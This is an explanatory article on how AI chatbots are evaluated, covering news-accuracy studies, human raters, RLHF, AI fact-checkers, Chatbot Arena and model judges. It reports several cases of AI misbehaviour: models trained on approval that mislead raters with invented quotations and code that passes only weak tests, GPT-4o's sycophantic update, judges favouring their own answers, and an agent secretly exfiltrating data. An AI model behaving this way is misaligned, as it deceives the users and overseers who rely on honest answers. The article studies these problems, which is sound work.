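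They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The rate varied widely by question. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A second round of checks may have made the grading more conservative, because the broadcasters reviewed every significant problem journalists had reported but didn't systematically look for ones journalists had missed.

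The journalists also judged whether a source was suitable. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. The quoted words came from Radio France, apart from a small change, so a check that only compared them with the source might have passed them. Gemini's link led to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

The setting was slightly artificial because each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, and the report calls on regulators to act. Neither point invalidates the grades, but a repeat by people with no stake in the result would be useful.

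### Testing the model or the product

In the EBU's study, staff typed each question into a new chat in the ordinary app or website. Researchers who ask thousands of questions usually use a program to send them through a developer interface, where the model may lack instructions, search tools or safeguards that it has in the consumer product.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots and search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American elections of November 2026. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

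Anthropic objected that the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the interface and the website and found similar results. If that is right, the interface explains little of Claude's high error rate. NPR itself saw Claude give registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

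A 2024 test had the same limitation. Election officials and AI researchers questioned five models through developer interfaces and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). Developer interfaces are a reasonable way to learn about a model, but a claim about what voters see needs at least some answers from the product they use.

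### Combining accuracy, sourcing and timeliness

News organisations like to report one headline figure, such as the EBU's 45%. An answer counted towards that figure if it had a significant problem of any kind, including inaccuracy, poor sourcing or missing context. The results for each assistant show how much this matters:

| | Significant accuracy problem | Significant sourcing problem | Any significant problem |
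|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 30% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 36% |

Gemini had the fewest serious inaccuracies but by far the worst overall result. An answer could be marked as having a significant sourcing problem just for giving no direct source, even if everything in it was true. Forum AI's study similarly reported that chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections, though only about 36% of the answers contained a factual error.

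Timeliness is harder to separate from accuracy. In Full Fact's test, some chatbots said the weekly payment to asylum seekers was £8.86, but it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. That answer is both outdated and wrong, so adding a timeliness score to an accuracy score would penalise the same mistake twice. Gemini's count of small-boat arrivals was no less wrong, but it would lose points only for accuracy.

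A combined grade roughly measures whether an editor would publish the answer. That is a sensible standard for a news service, because readers need sources to check what they read. But the grade is a poor estimate of how often an assistant misinforms people, and developers can't tell from it whether to work on the facts or on the links.

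## Human raters asked whether an answer is correct

Few evaluators can hire journalists or fact-checkers for every test, so they usually ask crowdworkers, who may spend only a few minutes on each answer. Developers also use these judgements in RLHF, so raters' mistakes can affect what a model learns. To find out how often raters are wrong, researchers need people with more time, training or information to judge the same answers.

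### What an overall score leaves out

Many evaluations ask raters for a single score. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what such a score reflects. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models and the rest reference versions from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or stating something false. Keeping the groups separate mattered because looking for errors changes how people score. When the error-checkers also gave overall scores, those scores followed the errors more closely.

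Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a text's overall score from its errors:

predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the predicted score of a text without errors. Each e is 1 if raters found that type of error and 0 if they didn't, and its weight w is the number of points the error takes off the predicted score if nothing else changes. The weights come from Lasso, a version of linear regression that sets a weight to zero unless it clearly improves the predictions.

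Six of the ten error types kept a weight above zero. Refusals lowered the score most, far more than factual errors or misrepresenting information in the request. The other four types, including harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so their zero weights don't show that raters would ignore them.

Factual errors may have a low weight because the people who gave overall scores did not care much about them or did not notice them. Another possible reason is that the error-checkers marked factual errors unreliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they agreed at 0.94 about refusals but only 0.64 about factual errors, the lowest figure for any type. Random mistakes in the marks would shrink the weight even if raters cared a great deal about accuracy. The regression is therefore good evidence that an overall score is a poor guide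 to factual errors, but weak evidence about what people value.

The low agreement isn't surprising, because anyone can spot a refusal by reading the text, but identifying a false statement may take some research. Error-checkers were told to use Wikipedia or Google. They were paid £0.60 for each pair of texts and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes.

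First impressions also seem to have influenced the marks. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that the model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as off topic. They also reported more factual errors in them, even though a summary of the wrong article is no more likely to contain false statements than a summary of the right one.

### Confident answers and missed errors

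In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 texts from five models. Hidden instructions told the models to write, for example, "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain tone. Because the tone might change how many errors a model really made, the researchers checked a sample themselves and called their labels "expert". The table shows the share of texts in which the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

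| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. The cautious texts probably did have fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. They checked 300 texts for each type of error, spread over five instructions, or about 60 for each row of the table. The percentages in the last column therefore represent only about 12, 6 and 14 faulty texts, and the true error rates may differ less between tones than they seem to. But crowdworkers marked errors about three times as often in cautious texts as in assertive ones, which is good evidence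 that a confident tone hides errors from raters, even if all three tones had the same true error rate. We can be less certain how many errors crowdworkers miss overall, since the researchers may have applied a stricter standard.

Texts that raters found more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show whether confidence raises the score or better answers sound more confident, but it is consistent with the known risk that RLHF rewards models for sounding sure. Llama 2 13B, the only model in the experiment trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

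### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this risk more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared small models before and after RLHF, measuring how often the answers were right and how often people thought they were right.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Then 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. The reference answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, an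 average of 34.

RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's judgements and then scores the first model's answers during training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a more general one trained on users' votes between chatbots' replies. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest official tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

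| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The reading questions had two options, so a rater guessing at random would be wrong about half the time. When the model had been trained with the general reward model, raters were wrong slightly less than half the time, and with the task-specific one they were wrong more than half the time. These error rates include some cases where raters were unsure, because Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection of the model's answer.

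The raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters hadn't become lazier. The result also didn't depend on a few gullible people, since 76% of raters made more mistakes after training with the general reward model.

Judging by raters' comments, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before training. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics the model invented looked more relevant. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

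Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that really were correct. Correctness then rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### The missing passages

Wen and colleagues describe their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had planned to build on the work, dispute this after examining its code. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, they report two serious faults in the reading task.

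First, the model in training received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient. These estimates are probably not far off, since GPT-4o picked the right answer at least 92% of the time when it had the full passage.

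Second, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text, so a model that couldn't find the answer had little to learn from it except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

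They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original set-up.

To separate these changes, they ran the training again with the new model and prompts but with the passages cut as before. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from the full passages. In the original training, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, but that didn't happen this time. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern, although Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that it does. The older model or the original prompts must also have contributed. The researchers didn't test which, partly because each run took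 about three days on eight expensive processors.

The original researchers replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong that the flawed rewards were part of the design, and that they never prompted or trained the model to deceive people. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They add that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception, but stand by their claim.

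The argument about busy raters has some merit. Raters often judge answers without reading the sources, and a reward model that learns from them will miss the same errors. But a rater with three minutes and a passage can look up a quotation, while the reward model couldn't check even one. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier research Wen and colleagues cite, judges who couldn't see the whole text had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Cutting the passage for the model that had to answer is harder to defend, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. Wen and colleagues' paper also didn't tell readers about the cuts. One appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received part of it.

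Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have no evidence that the original raters' verdicts were recorded or scored wrongly. Those raters had the full passages. The finding that they accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, and it shows that approval can rise without any gain in correctness. It also shows that a rater's error rate depends on how persuasive the model's wrong answers are, so an evaluator who measures raters' accuracy on one model's answers can't assume it will be the same on another model's.

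The experiment no longer offers good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, or that the effect would be as large in practice. Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is real and don't dispute that training on people's feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The programming result is better supported. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

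### Combining people with an AI checker

An evaluator can combine human raters' verdicts with those of an AI system. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Crowdworkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and could search the web to do so.

Single raters gave the right verdict 75.1% of the time. Jain and colleagues scored "can't confidently assess" as wrong, so some of the errors were abstentions. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, a majority vote raised accuracy to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote). If five such raters made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain means that raters tended to be wrong about the same sentences, so adding more raters would help less than it would if their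 errors were independent.

The AI checker did better, at 87.7%. Much like SAFE, it searched the web for each claim in the sentence, and it set out its quotations, reasoning and verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the checker's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated.

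People were still useful where the checker was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then showed raters the web evidence the checker had found. This raised the majority's accuracy on those 280 sentences to 84.5% and overall accuracy to 91.3%.

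| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Single raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with raters deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw the checker's evidence | 91.3% |

In the best combination, people decided only 15% of the sentences, and it gave about 67 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences and didn't test it on a separate set, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

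### Evidence and verdicts

Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of presenting the checker's work to raters, with a separate group for each and another group that had no help. Three of the groups had these results on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
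| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other numbers in its row, not taken from a published figure. Verdicts helped raters most when the checker was right and hurt them badly when it was wrong. People over-relied on the AI, giving up their own view for its verdict even when they would have judged a sentence correctly by themselves. This happened despite an on-screen warning that the verdict could be incorrect, and an extra payment for accuracy didn't remove the effect.

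Raters who see evidence without a verdict have to reach their own conclusion. A quotation from a web page can be useful even when the checker has misread it, so these raters could benefit from the checker's search without copying its mistake. They also spent longer on each sentence than raters without help, perhaps because they were following the links. Showing verdicts was especially risky here because the sentences chosen were the ones the checker was least sure about, and its verdict was wrong on about four in ten of them. On easier sentences, where the checker was nearly always right, deferring to it would have led to far fewer mistakes.

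The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is well supported, because chance would produce so large a drop less than 0.1% of the time. The benefit of showing evidence is less certain. Chance would produce a gain of that size about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but Jain and colleagues made nine such comparisons, which raises the odds that at least one would show such a gain by chance. The evidence group's overall accuracy was also not significantly higher than that of the group shown evidence, reasoning and verdicts.

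In another version, raters saw two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This avoided over-reliance, but raters were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. Together, the two arguments were very long, and many raters may have ignored them.

Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two most likely answers. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right but didn't rise significantly when it was wrong. Splitting a question into smaller ones for people to answer, without showing them the model's answers, didn't produce the same imbalance.

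But splitting a question can also mislead people if an AI answers the parts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which three raters without help all chose the correct option, A. Another three saw the question in pieces, with the AI's answer to each, and all chose B. Most of the AI's answers favored B. The example comes from the top of a ranking by size of effect, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

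### Why the help stopped working

When Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, the benefit of evidence had almost disappeared. Many raters had by then practised on this task or similar ones, and single raters without help were right on 82.7% of the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining the AI checker with a majority vote of unaided raters gave 90.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% when the raters were shown the evidence. Practised raters could presumably find much of the same evidence on their own.

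Some kinds of help now made raters less accurate. On the difficult sentences, single raters without help were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 70.0% for those who saw the checker's evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. As people improve, they can lose more accuracy by deferring to a checker that hasn't improved.

Practice, rather than the evidence, may also explain some of the difference between the 91.3% and the 89.3% from the first round. Jain and colleagues needed many ratings per sentence for the later experiment, so they let people from earlier rounds take part again. Raters in the first round had less experience. People and the checker still fairly clearly did better together than the checker did alone, since this held for both inexperienced and practised raters.

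### Where the reference labels come from

All these accuracy figures depend on someone's judgment of which verdicts were right. In Jain and colleagues' study, three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the reference. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate.

But if the trained raters mislabelled 4% of the sentences, that would be 77 wrong labels, more than the best combination's lead of 67 correct verdicts over the AI checker alone. These mistakes would mostly add noise if they were independent of the other raters' mistakes, but trained raters, crowdworkers and the AI checker all search the same web. If a popular website has a date wrong, all of them may accept it, and the wrong verdict will be scored as correct. The difficult sentences, where adding human raters improved the results, are also the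 ones that the trained raters were most likely to mislabel.

Labels also depend on conventions. Jain and colleagues told raters to count an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. A careful rater who didn't accept that rule could lose points without getting any facts wrong. The AI checker had learned from examples written by people with detailed guidance on such cases, which may have given it an advantage over crowdworkers who had only a short tutorial.

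Raters can be marked wrong because the label is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a case in which raters judged whether a record of an AI agent's actions was suspicious. An AI assistant called it suspicious and the raters agreed, which was counted as over-reliance on the assistant. The researchers then read the record and found that the agent had smuggled data out. The label had apparently recorded whether the agent completed its secret task, not whether it had behaved suspiciously.

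Programs are easier to check because a computer can run the tests, although people still have to write tests that cover the important cases. For most factual claims, the standard is another human judgement, made with more time or training. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, since there may be no experts clearly more accurate than the system they are checking. Evaluators can re-examine cases where a strong checker disagrees with the label, as OpenAI did with the 56 disputed answers in SimpleQA, but this misses any label errors that the checker shares.

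## Chatbot Arena and preference as a measure of helpfulness

Much of what people ask of chatbots, such as a gentler version of an email, has no right answer for fact-checkers to identify, so evaluators often ask people which of two replies they prefer. The best-known ranking based on these preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a free public website that university researchers launched in 2023. A company now runs it under the name Arena. In June 2026 Arena reported 82 million votes, more than 10 million monthly users and annualised revenue of $100 million.

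### From votes to a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors type any question and get answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

Ranking models by their average win rate would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank players of sports and games. It gives each model a strength, ξ, and assumes that

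P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena publishes them on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With R as the published score, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads B by 70 points, A should win about 60% of their battles, because 1/(1 + 10^(−70/400)) is about 0.60. If B also leads C by 70 points, A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. That prediction assumes a model is equally strong against every opponent. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

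The leading models now have very close scores. In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and the tenth model had 1,501, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家. The formula predicts that the first would beat the tenth only about 54% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502 points, one fewer than the older Claude Opus 4.6, but it was first in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages.

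### What a vote is evidence of

A vote shows which answer one visitor liked better, on a question that the visitor chose. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and 77% of the early conversations were in English.

The choice of questions can greatly affect how far one model leads another. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model to pick the better answer. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming Python games and 53% of those on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of nearly 600 and about 20 points on Arena's scale. The figures are rough because there were so few prompts, but the two models would have ranked almost level on a site whose visitors mostly asked for film recommendations.

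Visitors can vote without checking any facts. Chiang and colleagues asked two graduate students to judge a random sample of battles again, using a search engine to check the facts, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Visitors agreed with individual students on 73% to 83% of the comparisons, while the students agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute most of this gap to visitors voting by mistake or overlooking factual errors. Against a small Llama 2 model, GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the comparisons when visitors judged them, and 89% and 87% when the two students did. Unchecked votes may therefore understate the lead of a more accurate model.

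Arena has since begun to measure accuracy separately. *Factuality in the Arena*, a post from July 2026, describes a system that, much like SAFE, searches the web for each checkable claim in both answers. It estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins. After checking more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's models tended to rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or hold steady. Visitors can now switch to a combined ranking in which factuality has a default weight of 25%.

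A model can get a good factuality score by saying little, as with FActScore, because an answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one. The checker could also make systematic mistakes, but random mistakes on single claims would largely average out over so many battles. The weak correlation is therefore fairly good evidence that preference scores measure something other than accuracy.

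A vote for one answer also doesn't show that the answer was good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new visitors can't fully explain the increase. The increase remained after the researchers adjusted for several measures of question difficulty, though harder questions might still explain some of it. The simplest explanation is that people came to expect more as other models improved.

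In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so comparisons seem more reliable over time than ratings of whether an answer is acceptable. A developer whose approval rate stays flat for a year may still have improved its model.

### Style control

Voters may reward long, neatly formatted answers regardless of content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

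P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote, which the program estimates together with the models' strengths. For length,

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length is divided by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

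Suppose that γ₁ is 1 and that two equally strong models write answers of 300 and 100 tokens with the same formatting. Then z₁ is 0.5, and the longer answer should win about 62% of the time. The ordinary formula would count this advantage as strength and rate the wordier model almost 90 points higher. Style control attributes the advantage to length instead.

When Li and colleagues applied the method in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because newer models on the site seemed more expressive.

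The adjusted ranking may not be the true one. Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational and that some causes of length also improve an answer. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes more and may be right more often, so style control could take away credit it deserves. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers would have to vary the length of answers at random while keeping their content the same.

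### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which ranked second on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. The site's operators, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, and The Decoder reports that the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

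They then tested the public version. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. Style, including the use of emojis, may not explain the whole drop, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. But the drop shows how much a developer can gain in the rankings by tuning a model for these voters.

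Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had a wider advantage. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on the site in the period leading up to the release of Llama 4. A developer could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Because every score is partly luck, the highest of several will on average be too high, even if all the variants are equally good.

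Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They tested the idea by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model, without telling the operators they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

In their published reply, Arena's operators said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. The main disagreement is about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. The operators objected that this gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen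 arbitrarily. They calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would, on average, score about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. That is far less than 100 points, but it was the gap between first and fifth place in late November 2026. More votes per variant would reduce both the error and the gain.

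New votes remove the effect of luck on a variant's score, but not the effect of choosing the variant that voters like most. The operators consider this a benefit because developers can find out which of their models people prefer. It is a benefit only if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality.

Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open models together received less than a third. They trained a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The gains on other tasks were limited. The operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as the judge instead of human votes. ArenaHard's rankings normally match Arena's very closely,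 but they could be less accurate for a model trained on Arena data, so the experiment is only moderate evidence about real votes.

The operators also denied favouring anyone. They said any developer could test variants privately, subject to capacity, and that they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several private variants. Arena shares those results only with the developer, although Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be public. But a model that was tested privately now carries a "preliminary" score until it has enough new votes after its release. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Under the rules LMArena (2025) published that September, high-scoring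 models appeared in battles more often, whereas public models now usually have equal chances of appearing.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers can also train models directly on users' approval. OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

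The update had added a reward to the model's reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before release, but none of the evaluations the company required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their thumbs-up rates, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

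The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that OpenAI had used in training. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, training on those clicks makes a model more flattering, and a test that counts clicks then records an improvement. The expert testers' unease was more informative because it didn't depend on clicks.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward, or how much flattery alone raises a rating. But it is good evidence that users can approve of a model that its developer considers worse for them. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters also approved of more answers after the model was trained, although the answers weren't correct more often.

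### Model judges

Collecting votes takes time, so researchers often ask a language model to choose the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) popularized this practice. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, and compared the choices of model judges with those of 58 experts and thousands of Arena visitors. The best model judges chose the same answer as people in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

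A judge can seem to do better than human raters just by learning which answers are popular, because people often disagree with each other. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer answer A. Two people picked at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a random person 80% of the time. If people are evenly split, every judge will agree with them half the time, however good it is.

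It makes more sense to have the judge predict what share of people would choose each answer, then check the prediction against the actual votes. Arena's AutoEval, which estimates a model's score without waiting for votes on it, already produces such predictions. A reward model gives a probability for each comparison, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and the ranking counts these probabilities as fractions of a vote. With enough votes, an evaluator can check how well calibrated the probabilities are even when people disagree, but this still only measures how well the judge predicts preferences.

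### Position, length and a judge's own answers

Some judges tend to pick whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Evaluators can detect this by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may really be better. The makers of AlpacaEval, an automatic test that uses a model judge, statistically corrected for length before Li and colleagues did something similar for human votes. But correcting for length may not be enough. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of the qualities developers want from a model.

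Model judges also tend to favour their own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that they chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose those responses. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, for example, that model would choose them in 68%. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text.

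Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, raise the possibility that strong models choose their own answers because those answers are better. Comparing model judges with people, as Arena did, can rule out this explanation only for differences in quality that voters notice. Voters may miss that an answer is correct if it looks less impressive than a wrong one, so researchers also need questions with answers they can check.

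### Agreement without truth

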